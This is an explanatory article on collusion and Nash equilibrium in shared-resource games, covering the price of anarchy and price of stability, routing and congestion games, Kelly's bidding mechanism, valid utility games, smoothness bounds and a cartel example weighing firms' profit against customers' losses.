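# Collusion and Nash equilibrium in shared-resource games: joint optimum, price of anarchy and price of collusion

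## What are the joint optimum, the Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy?

When several users share a resource, such as boats fishing a lake, drivers on a toll-free road or companies selling the same product in one market, each one's use leaves less for the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers two reference points for such situations. At a Nash equilibrium, each user pursues its own return and none can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Under collusion, the users choose together to maximise their combined return. The term is neutral here and covers both price-fixing and a catch limit that all the boats on a lake agree to. The combined return under collusion is never lower than at the equilibrium and is usually higher. Economists and computer scientists measure the gap with ratios, the best known of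 which is the price of anarchy.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. A payoff can be anything a player wants more of, such as profit. Some models instead use costs, such as minutes of delay, which each player wants to minimize.

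A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what everyone else does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own action. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a combination "self-countering" and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may choose at random among their actions. Nash also noted that two equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs.

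An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described by Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, each player bears a cost of 4 at the only equilibrium but would bear 2 if both coordinated. The coordinated outcome is not an equilibrium because each player can lower its own cost by deviating from it.

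The joint payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs. The joint optimum is the combination of actions that maximizes this sum, which is also what the players would choose if they all colluded. Adding payoffs only makes sense if they share a unit, such as money or time, and Roughgarden and Tardos consider only such cases. Social welfare is the total used to judge the outcome, and it may include people outside the game. Many papers use "joint payoff" and "social welfare" interchangeably. For example, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2014) defines social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs. This is harmless unless the players' actions can hurt people outside the game.

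### A shared resource with n users

Suppose n users share a resource. User i takes an amount x_i, and X stands for the total that all of them take. Each unit taken returns b − X, so user i earns

x_i(b − X).

The number b is the return on a unit when hardly anyone uses the resource, and each additional unit of use lowers the return on every unit by one. On a lake, x_i might be the hours a boat spends fishing and b − X the catch per hour, which drops as the lake gets crowded.

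To find the equilibrium, hold the others' use fixed and call it Y. User i then earns x_i(b − Y − x_i), which is zero when x_i is 0 and zero again when x_i is b − Y. The curve between those points is a parabola with its peak halfway, so the best response is x_i = (b − Y)/2. Rearranged, this means x_i = b − X. The right-hand side is the same for every user, so at equilibrium all of them take the same amount x, with x = b − nx, and therefore

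x_i = b/(n+1).

Each user earns b²/(n+1)², and the joint payoff is nb²/(n+1)².

The joint optimum maximizes the joint payoff X(b − X), which depends only on the total X. By the same parabola argument, the peak is at X = b/2, where the payoff equals b²/4. Any division of b/2 among the users gives the same joint payoff. If they split it evenly, each takes b/(2n) and earns b²/(4n).

With b = 15 and two users, each takes 5 at the equilibrium, each unit returns 5, and each user earns 25. If they collude and split the use evenly, each takes 3.75, each unit returns 7.5, and each user earns 28.125. Each uses a quarter less and earns an eighth more. But 3.75 each is not an equilibrium. If one user keeps taking 3.75, the other's best response is to take 5.625, which earns 31.64 and reduces the first user's earnings to 21.09. If the two then take turns giving their best response, they take 4.69, 5.16,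 4.92 and so on, approaching 5.

This is a textbook example. An earlier version of the selfishness-level paper, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), cites a 2005 exercise by Osborne and a 2007 text by Tardos and Vazirani for it. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* work through the case b = 1 under the name "tragedy of the commons". The same algebra describes Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) gives the matching equilibrium for any number of firms, with b replaced by the highest possible price minus the unit cost of production.

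When users differ, the joint optimum can leave one of them worse off than the equilibrium does. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses this payoff with a separate value b_i for each agent and defines the optimum, as above, by the sum of payoffs. Suppose one user's value is 15 and the other's is 12. At the equilibrium they take 6 and 3 and earn 36 and 9, a total of 45. At the joint optimum the first user takes 7.5 and earns 56.25, while the second takes nothing and earns nothing. The total is higher, but the second user would agree to this only in return for a payment of at least 9. This problem does not arise when the users are identical and split the optimal use evenly.

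### Why the equilibrium overuses the resource

When a user takes slightly more, the extra use earns b − X per unit but lowers the return on all the units that people are already taking. The user bears that loss on its own x_i units, and the other users bear it on their X − x_i units. A self-interested user counts only its own loss and stops when b − X has fallen to x_i. A group that colludes counts the whole loss and stops earlier, when b − X has fallen to X. The difference, X − x_i, is the harm per extra unit that each user does to the others and leaves out of its own calculation. Economists call this an externality.

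With two users, each takes 5 and earns 25 at the equilibrium. If one cuts back to 4, it earns 24 and the other earns 30. The joint payoff rises by 4, but the user who cut back loses 1 while the other gains 5. A lone user has no one else to harm, so it takes b/2, the same total as the colluding group.

Apt and Schäfer add a multiple α of the joint payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which a joint optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. For the shared resource, the selfishness level is infinite. At the optimum, a tiny change in total use barely changes the joint payoff, so caring about the joint payoff gives nobody a reason to hold back, while at least one user still gains privately by taking a little more. The definition requires the exact optimum, though, and a finite α can bring users close to it. With b = 15, two users and α =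 1, each user takes about 4.29, and together they earn 55.1 of the possible 56.25. Larger values of α bring them closer still.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of a game is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium. For games with costs, it is the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. Either way it is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the worst equilibrium is as good as the optimum. Some writers, including Roughgarden and Tardos, invert the payoff version, which gives 8/9 instead of 9/8 for the two-user example.

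In the shared-resource game, with the joint payoff as the measure of welfare, the ratio is b²/4 divided by nb²/(n+1)². The b² cancels, which leaves

price of anarchy = (n+1)²/(4n).

This ratio is 9/8 for two users and 4/3 for three. The formula expands to n/4 + 1/2 + 1/(4n), so in a large group each additional user adds about a quarter to the ratio, which grows without limit. With b = 15, the joint optimum is worth 56.25 for any number of users, and the equilibrium compares with it as follows.

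| Users | Total use at equilibrium | Joint payoff at equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 42.19 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 31.25 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 13.64 | 18.60 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 14.85 | 2.21 | 25.5 |

With a hundred users, total use is so close to 15 that each unit returns almost nothing, and the users together lose 96 percent of what the resource could yield.

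This growth does not depend on the return falling in a straight line. In *Concave Pro-rata Games*, Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues (2023) studied a general version in which players contribute to a pool, the pool pays out a function of the total, and the players divide the payout in proportion to their contributions. The payout function is concave (roughly, each extra unit adds less than the one before), starts at zero, rises, and eventually falls back to zero, as X(b − X) does. Under a mild further condition, they proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all players contribute the same amount, and that the total is too high whenever there is more than one player. The price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to the number of players.

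The ratio comes from computer science. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria*, under the name "coordination ratio", to measure how much performance the Internet loses because its users act without a central authority. Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) used it in the journal version of their paper because the older term had faded from use.

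In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, several agents each send traffic over one of a few parallel links, and the delay on a link equals its traffic. The simplest case has two identical links and two agents with one unit of traffic each. At the optimum, each agent takes its own link and the busiest link carries 1. If each agent instead picks a link by tossing a coin, the result is an equilibrium, because neither can reduce its expected delay by choosing differently. The busiest link then carries 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, so its expected load is 1.5, and the ratio of this load to the optimum is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are.

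They measured welfare by the load on the busiest link, but the choice of measure can greatly change the price of anarchy. In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias studied games in which each player chooses a set of resources and the cost of a resource rises linearly with its number of users. The price of anarchy in these games is at most 5/2 when measured by the average player's cost, but it can grow with the square root of the number of players when measured by the worst-off player's cost.

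### The worst equilibrium and the best one

When a game has several equilibria, one must be chosen to compare with the optimum. Earlier research on networks had used the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst, because they wanted to measure the loss from a lack of coordination, and getting everyone to the best equilibrium would already require some coordination. Using the worst equilibrium also gives a guarantee. If the price of anarchy is close to 1, every equilibrium is nearly optimal, and a central authority could improve the outcome only slightly. The guarantee assumes that the players reach an equilibrium, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou describe as not trivial without coordination.

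The price of stability is the ratio that uses the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argued that it suits settings where a protocol proposes a solution that each user can accept or reject, because the protocol's designer will naturally propose the best outcome that nobody wants to leave. In their example of how far apart the two ratios can be, k users all need to connect the same two points, and there are two links, one costing 1 and the other costing k. Users of a link share its cost equally. If there are ten users and all of them use the link that costs 10, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the other link would also pay 1. Nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10. All ten using the cheaper link is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 1. The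 price of anarchy is therefore 10 and the price of stability is 1.

A small change to the shared-resource game creates the same kind of gap. As written above, the return b − X can go negative, the game has only one equilibrium, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability both equal (n+1)²/(4n). *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* uses a version in which payoffs cannot fall below zero, so an exhausted resource is worthless but nobody makes a loss. If b = 15 and two users take 15 each, both earn nothing, and neither can earn anything by cutting back alone, because the other's use is enough to exhaust the resource. This is an equilibrium with a joint payoff of zero, so the price of anarchy is infinite, while the price of stability is still 9/8. Which ratio better describes a real lake depends on whether its users could plausibly get stuck in total exhaustion, which can't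 be determined from the formula.

### What full collusion would gain

If welfare means the players' joint payoff, collusion by all the players reaches the optimum by definition, because colluding means maximising that sum. The price of anarchy is then the joint payoff under full collusion divided by the joint payoff at the worst equilibrium, so it measures what the players would gain by colluding from there. For two users of the shared resource, the price of anarchy is 9/8, so collusion would raise their joint payoff by 12.5 percent. For ten users, collusion would roughly triple it. If there are several equilibria, the price of stability measures the gain for players who already coordinate on the best one. In the network with two links, those players would gain nothing by colluding.

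The identity fails if some users stay out of the agreement, because a coalition of three boats on a lake with five maximises only its own catch. It also fails if welfare includes anyone besides the players. When firms share a market, for example, the output that maximises their joint profit means a higher price for their customers.

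## How far can equilibrium fall short of the optimum when agents share a resource?

In the shared-resource game, the price of anarchy keeps growing as users are added. For many other ways of sharing a resource, it has a fixed upper limit. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, drivers at equilibrium spend at most a third more total time on the road than they would under the best routing, however large the city is. If users bid for shares of a communication link, at equilibrium they get at least three quarters of the value the link could provide. These limits apply to whole classes of games, and the price of anarchy of a class is the highest ratio that any game in it can reach.

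### Drivers who are each a tiny part of the traffic

Choosing a route is the standard example of a congestion game, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. When each user is negligibly small, like one car in a city, the equilibrium is a Wardrop equilibrium, in which all used routes between two points take equally long and no unused route is faster.

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of the Price of Anarchy*, trace the standard example to the economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920. Two roads join the same two points. One takes an hour whatever the traffic. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the first. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, and the average trip lasts one hour. If only a fraction x took it, the average would be x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is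 lowest, at 3/4 of an hour, when x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. At the optimum, half the drivers need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so those on the slow road would rather switch.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that no network does worse than Pigou's if the time on each road is az + b, where z is the traffic and a and b are not negative. A short proof runs as follows. Let z be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and y the traffic at the optimum. At equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route, so if we froze the travel times and moved everyone to their optimal routes, the total time could not fall. The total equilibrium cost C is therefore at most the sum of (az + b)y over all roads. For any y and z,

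yz ≤ y² + z²/4,

because the right side minus the left side equals (y − z/2)². It follows that (az + b)y is at most (ay + b)y plus a quarter of (az + b)z. Adding this up over the roads gives C ≤ C* + C/4, where C* is the optimal cost, and so C ≤ (4/3)C*. In Pigou's network, y is exactly half of z on the congestible road, so the inequality holds with equality there.

The limit is higher if costs rise more steeply. Suppose Pigou's second road takes x^d hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium and the average trip is still an hour, but the optimum falls to 0.62 hours for d = 2 and 0.47 hours for d = 4. The resulting ratio is

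1 / (1 − d(d+1)^(−(d+1)/d)),

and *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026) derives the same formula as the bound for every network whose costs are polynomials of degree at most d. It gives 1.33 for d = 1, 1.63 for d = 2 and 2.15 for d = 4, and it grows without limit, roughly in proportion to d/log d. So selfish routing has a modest worst case only for costs that do not rise too sharply.

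### A finite number of players

A player who makes up a noticeable part of the traffic slows a road down by joining it. In a two-driver network from Roughgarden's 2016 lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, adding a road increases the total travel time. The upper route is a road that takes 2 minutes per car, followed by one that always takes 12. The lower route is a road that always takes 5 minutes, followed by one that takes 5 minutes per car. With one driver on each route, the trips take 14 and 10 minutes, and neither driver gains by switching. When an instant shortcut opens from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one, the upper driver can cut the trip to 12 minutes by taking it. The lower driver's trip then takes 15 minutes, so that driver also switches to the upper road and the shortcut, and both trips take 14 minutes. The total rises from 24 to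 28 minutes, a ratio of 7/6.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 for finitely many players and costs of the form az + b. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved the same bound independently in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*. For simplicity, let the cost of each resource be its number of users. Let s be the equilibrium and s* the optimum, and let a resource have z users at s and y users at s*.

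1. At the equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to its choice in s*. If it did switch, it would meet at most z + 1 users on each resource, counting itself. So its current cost is at most the sum of z + 1 over the resources it uses in s*.
2. Add these inequalities over all players. The left side becomes the total cost at equilibrium, C(s), which is the sum of z² over the resources, since z users each pay z. On the right side, each resource appears once for each of its y users at the optimum, so the total is the sum of y(z + 1).
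3. For all whole numbers y and z that are not negative, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². The right side of step 2 is therefore at most (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).
4. Subtract (1/3)C(s) from both sides. This leaves (2/3)C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*), and so C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

The inequality in step 3 is obvious for y = 0. For y = 1 it reduces to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number z but fails for z = 1.5. For y of 2 or more, the right side is always larger. Putting back a slope a multiplies both sides by a, and a fixed cost b adds only terms that satisfy the inequality anyway. The "+1", which is the player's own effect on the road it joins, does not appear in the proof for tiny drivers, and it raises the limit from 4/3 to 5/2.

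Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that three players are enough to reach the limit. There are six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃. Each player i can use either hᵢ and gᵢ, or the other two h's and the next g, where g₁ follows g₃. If everyone takes the two-resource option, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 2. If everyone takes the three-resource option, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched alone would be the third user of one resource and the second user of another, so their cost would still be 5. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio is 5/2. With only two players, the worst ratio is 2.

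Awerbuch and colleagues found that the limit rises to 2.618 if players differ in size. For polynomial costs of degree d, it grows roughly as d raised to a multiple of d, much faster than the d/log d rate that applies when each driver adds a negligible share of the traffic.

All of these proofs assume that a and b are not negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that if b can be negative, the price of anarchy has no limit, even with two players and with costs that are positive and rising over the relevant range. For example, let roads A and B each cost 0.01 with one user and 1.02 with two, and let road C cost 0.01 with one user and 1.01 with two. These costs are straight lines with negative b that cross zero just below one user. One player can use A and C, or B alone. The other can use B and C, or A alone. If both use C, each has a cost of 1.02,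 and neither gains by switching alone to a single road, which would also cost 1.02. If both use their single roads, each has a cost of 0.01. The equilibrium therefore costs 102 times the optimum. A straight line fitted to measured delays could have a negative intercept, and the 5/2 guarantee would then no longer apply.

### Bidding for shares of a resource

The manager of a communication link can ration its capacity, whereas nobody rations space on an open road. Kelly proposed one way to do this in 1997. Each user bids an amount of money, pays it, and receives a fraction of the capacity equal to their bid divided by the sum of all bids. The price of a unit of capacity is therefore the sum of the bids divided by the total capacity. The manager doesn't need to know how much the capacity is worth to anyone.

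Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, compared two assumptions about the bidders. A price-taking user treats the price as fixed and buys until one more unit is worth exactly the price to it. If all users do this, the last unit is worth the same to everyone who has any, so no transfer of capacity could raise total utility. Kelly had proved that this outcome is optimal. A price-anticipating user knows that a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity it was already getting. If the link has capacity 1 and the user holds a share d, its best bid satisfies

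(value of one more unit) × (1 − d) = price.

A user with a tiny share of the link behaves almost like a price taker, while a user with half the link behaves as if extra capacity were worth half its true value. Large users therefore hold back, and some of the capacity goes to users who value it less.

On a link of capacity 1, one user values capacity at 1 per unit, and many small users value it at 1/2. The optimum gives everything to the first user, for a total utility of 1. Price takers would reach this outcome at a price of 1, which is too high for the small users. With price-anticipating users, the equilibrium price is 1/2, which the small users are willing to pay. The first user's share d satisfies 1 × (1 − d) = 1/2, so it takes half the link. It bids 1/4, and the small users together bid another 1/4. Total utility is 1/2 from the first user plus 1/2 × 1/2 from the small users, or 3/4.

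Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no case is worse, provided that each user's utility rises with its share, with diminishing returns, and is not negative at zero. Their proof replaces each utility with a straight line that has the same slope at the user's equilibrium share. The equilibrium depends only on these slopes, so it stays the same, and the ratio cannot improve. The proof therefore only needs to cover users with constant values per unit. Set the highest value to 1 and let d be the share of the user who has it. Any other user with a positive share d′ and value v must satisfy v(1 − d′) = 1 − d, so v is at least 1 − d. Total utility is then at least d + (1 − d)², which is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Approaching this limit requires many small users. With only two users, the same formulas give a worst case of about 0.83.

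In the notation used here, the price of anarchy is 4/3, the same as for drivers with linear costs. Johari and Tsitsiklis pointed out the resemblance but left open whether the two games are connected. They noted that steep delay curves can make the routing ratio arbitrarily large, while the bidding limit holds for every utility function of the kind just described. The bidding limit also extends to networks in which users bid separately on each link. The follow-up, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, lets the link supply more capacity at a cost, which raises the limit on the loss from 25 percent to 34 percent.

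Welfare here is the users' total utility before payments, because the payments only move money from the users to the manager. The users' joint payoff subtracts these payments, so colluding users would be maximising something other than welfare.

### Covering tasks and other valid utility games

The Kelly bound depends on the details of one mechanism. Vetta (2002) found a weaker guarantee for the broad class of valid utility games, in which the equilibrium always reaches at least half of the optimum.

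A covering game is a simple member of the class. Each agent chooses a task, the total is the combined value of the tasks that at least one agent does, and each agent earns what it adds to the total. Suppose agent 1 can do task A or task B, each worth 1, while agent 2 can do task A or stay idle. If agent 1 does A and agent 2 stays idle, the total is 1. Agent 1 would also earn 1 at B, and agent 2 would add nothing at A, so neither gains by switching. In the optimum, agent 1 does B and agent 2 does A, for a total of 2.

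In general, a valid utility game must meet the following conditions:

- Adding actions never lowers welfare.
- Returns diminish, so an action adds less when more actions are already in place.
- Each player earns at least what its presence adds to welfare.
- The players' payoffs add up to no more than welfare.

The proof has the same structure as the one for congestion games. At equilibrium, each player earns at least what it would earn by switching alone to its action in the optimum, which is at least the welfare that action would add to the others' current actions. Because returns diminish, the action would add no more than this if all the current actions, and the optimal actions of the players before it in some fixed order, were already in place. Summed over the players, these last additions equal the welfare of all current and optimal actions together, minus current welfare. Adding actions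 never lowers welfare, so the sum is at least W* − W, where W* is the optimal welfare and W is the equilibrium welfare. The players' payoffs therefore total at least W* − W. They also total at most W, so W ≥ W* − W, and W is at least half of W*.

The conditions also explain why the shared-resource game has no such limit. Its payoffs add up to the joint payoff, each user earns more than it adds to the joint payoff, and returns diminish. But the game violates the condition that adding actions never lowers welfare, because each unit of use beyond a total of b/2 reduces the joint payoff. Agents who double up on a task waste their own effort, but a boat that joins a crowded lake also reduces what the others catch.

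Two recent papers study games in which players have limited information. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, studied valid utility games in which each player has private information, such as a commuter's schedule, and compared the equilibrium with an optimum chosen by someone who knows everything. If the players' information is independent, the price of anarchy is still 2 for several kinds of equilibrium. If it is correlated, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of players. (Fujii writes these ratios as 1/2 and 1/√n.) Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, studied covering games among autonomous agents with poor communications, such as drones at a disaster site. They start from an equilibrium of the game with full communication in which every agent would strictly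 lose by switching. To preserve it, each agent needs to hear only from agents doing tasks that it could do itself and that are worth more than its own. With just these links, that equilibrium is the only one left, and the worst-case guarantee is at least as good as with full communication. The result requires that no agent has two available tasks of equal value, and that all the agents can do separate tasks.

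### Why the limits hold without an equilibrium

Players may never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that this matters less than it seems, because the proofs above barely use the assumption that they do. A game with costs is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and s*,

the sum of what each player would pay by switching alone from s to its action in s* ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

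For μ below 1, this inequality limits the price of anarchy to at most λ/(1 − μ). Congestion games with linear costs have λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives a bound of 5/2. The inequality holds for every outcome s, not only equilibria. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no player gains by switching to its action in s*.

The same argument works for any behaviour that rules out such gains on average. Suppose the players repeat the game many times. A player has no regret if its average cost is at most what it would have been with the best single action in hindsight, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Simple learning algorithms guarantee no regret. If all players have no regret, each one's average cost is at most what it would have been had it always played its action in s*, plus such a shrinking amount. Adding over players and applying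 the smoothness inequality in every round shows that the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an amount that shrinks to zero.

No-regret play can differ greatly from a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Roughgarden, four players each choose one of six links, numbered 0 to 5, and the cost of a link is its number of users. If the players choose different links, each has a cost of 1, which is both a Nash equilibrium and the optimum. Suppose instead that in each round the players occupy either the three even links or the three odd ones, with two players on one link and one on each of the others, and that they cycle through all such arrangements. Each player's average cost is then 1.5. A player who always used the same link would find it empty half the time and share it with one other player on average the other half, so its average cost would also be 1.5. The players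 therefore have no regret, yet in any round a player could have had a cost of 1 by moving to the next link. A joint random choice of this kind, in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is stricter, since no player can gain by deviating even after learning its assigned action. The smoothness bound applies to both.

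Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) had already proved in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* that no-regret play satisfies the 5/2 limit in linear congestion games and the limit of 2 in valid utility games. In valid utility games, the limit holds even if additional players behave arbitrarily. The no-regret assumption matters, because earlier research had found that if players of a valid utility game take turns playing best responses to the current situation, the ratio can be as high as the number of players. This happens because each player pursues short-term gains that the next move destroys.

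A weaker limit holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. In linear congestion games, their price of anarchy is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), as long as ε is below 2. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.89, compared with 2.5 for exact equilibria.

In some games, a price of anarchy that holds for one kind of play does not hold for another. When players with the same options each choose one of several parallel links with linear costs, the worst ratio is 4/3 if they do not randomise. In the example with six links, it is also an equilibrium for each player to choose a link by rolling a die, and each then has an expected cost of 1.5 instead of 1. That ratio exceeds 4/3, and smoothness bounds also cover randomised equilibria, so no smoothness proof can establish the 4/3 limit. The gap can be much larger when welfare is measured by the load on the busiest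 link. Blum and colleagues showed that with n links, no-regret play can then be worse than the optimum by a factor on the order of √n, while the worst Nash equilibrium is only about log n/log log n times worse.

### Exact limits for tolls and designed payoffs

Smoothness gives exact limits on how far equilibrium in a congestion game can fall short of the optimum, for any set of allowed cost functions, as long as social cost is the sum of the players' costs. This condition fails with tolls. A toll changes what drivers pay, and so which route they choose, but it does not count towards social cost because it is not a delay. Designers of robot teams face the same situation when they choose each robot's payoff to produce good collective behaviour.

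In *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) showed that ordinary smoothness is no longer exact in such games. They proposed a condition that replaces the sum of players' costs after switching with the social cost plus the total increase in their costs from switching. At an equilibrium this increase cannot be negative, so the proof still works even when the social cost does not equal the sum of players' costs.

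They then turned the search for the worst case into a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints, which computers solve routinely. For this purpose, all that matters about each resource is how many players use it at the equilibrium only, at the optimum only, and at both. The program finds the weights on each type of resource that minimise the optimal cost, with the equilibrium conditions satisfied and the equilibrium cost fixed at 1. The result is the exact price of anarchy and a game that attains it. A modified program finds the tolls that minimise the price of anarchy. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) gives a similar program for agents who can see only some of the others' choices, for any pattern of who sees whom.

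Even the best tolls of this kind, which depend only on conditions on each road, do not bring the ratio down to 1.

### How typical is the worst case?

In the three-player game with ratio 5/2, each player has a cost of 5 whether it stays or switches. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that in any congestion game that attains the worst ratio for its class, with or without tolls, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action at the optimum. They measure how far a game is from this indifference with the stability margin S, which is the sum of the extra costs each player would incur by switching alone to its optimal action, divided by the social cost at equilibrium. In games without tolls, adding the margin to the smoothness proof limits the ratio to 5/(2 + 3S) for linear costs, so a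 margin of 10 percent lowers the limit from 2.5 to 2.17. They also compute limits for games with tolls, and in some cases without tolls their limits are strictly lower than those from the smoothness argument.

This is less reassuring than the word "fragile" suggests. Suppose the two-resource option in the three-player game carried an additional fixed cost of 0.1 for each player. Switching would then cost 5.1 instead of 5, so every player would strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio would still be 5/2.1, or 2.38. The result does show that if players strongly prefer the equilibrium to their part in the optimum, the equilibrium can't be very inefficient.

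Total travel time can also fall when drivers tolerate slightly slower routes. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* considers drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic and accept any route within a small margin ε of the fastest. When travel times increase linearly with traffic, the best such outcome can reduce total travel time below the exact equilibrium by a fraction of about √ε, so a tolerance of 1 percent could save up to about 10 percent. The saving is smaller, proportional to ε, in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side.

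The amount of traffic matters more than either of these. Suppose the total traffic in Pigou's network is M instead of 1. At equilibrium, drivers fill the congestible road until it takes an hour, and the rest take the other road. At the optimum, half as many drivers take the congestible road as at equilibrium.

| Traffic M | Total time at equilibrium | Total time at optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
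| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.03 |

The equilibrium falls furthest short of the optimum, as a proportion of total travel time, at a single level of traffic. With few drivers, it is best for everyone to take the congestible road, so the equilibrium is optimal. With many, the equilibrium still wastes a quarter of an hour-unit, but that is a small share of the total travel time.

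This pattern is general. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic for a large class of cost functions, including all polynomials, whatever the shape of the network. This fits earlier findings for real road networks, such as a 2008 study of Boston's roads in which the ratio starts at 1, rises unevenly with traffic and then returns to 1. But Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also constructed a network of three parallel roads, with costs that fluctuate as they rise, in which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic. The ratio can also stay above 1 as traffic approaches capacity if the links have a hard limit, as in a queue whose waiting time becomes infinite when it is full, even with two links.

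In the shared-resource game, the share of the potential lost at equilibrium doesn't depend on the scale of the resource. A rich lake and a poor one lose the same share if the same number of boats fish them.

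## If everyone colludes, is society better off than at the Nash equilibrium?

Collusion by all the players can help or hurt people outside the game. A cartel of identical producers gains less than its customers lose. Colluding bidders gain at the expense of the seller. On a congested network, colluding firms can raise society's total welfare because their higher price keeps some users away. The remaining users still pay more.

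### Producers and their customers

Suppose n firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − X when total output is X. A firm that sells x_i earns x_i(1 − X), which is the payoff in the shared-resource game with b = 1. So at the equilibrium each firm sells 1/(n+1), while a cartel of all the firms sells 1/2 in total.

The price also affects the customers, who are not players. The last unit sold is worth 1 − X to its buyer, and earlier units are worth more, so X units are worth X − X²/2 to the customers as a group. They pay X(1 − X), and the difference, X²/2, is the consumer surplus. Payments only move money from customers to firms, so social welfare, the sum of consumer surplus and profit, is X − X²/2.

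At the optimum, the firms sell 1 unit at a price of zero, and welfare is 1/2. At the equilibrium, total output is n/(n+1), and welfare is

n/(n+1) − n²/(2(n+1)²) = n(n+2)/(2(n+1)²).

Under a full cartel, welfare is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, however many firms belong to it.

| Outcome | Total output | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cartel | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
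| Equilibrium, 2 firms | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Equilibrium, 3 firms | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Equilibrium, 10 firms | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.413 | 0.496 |
| Optimum | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If two firms form a cartel, their joint profit rises by 1/36 and their customers lose 7/72, which is three and a half times as much. This is because a fall in the price is not a loss to society. When a firm sells one more unit, the price drops on everything already being sold, but customers save what the firms lose on those units. Society therefore gains the value of the extra unit, which is positive as long as the price is. On a lake, by contrast, when one boat's fishing reduces what the others catch, nobody receives the fish they fail to catch.

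The price of anarchy is (n+1)²/(4n) when only the firms count and (n+1)²/(n(n+2)) when their customers count too. Both formulas happen to give 9/8 for two firms, but for ten firms they give 3.03 and 1.008.

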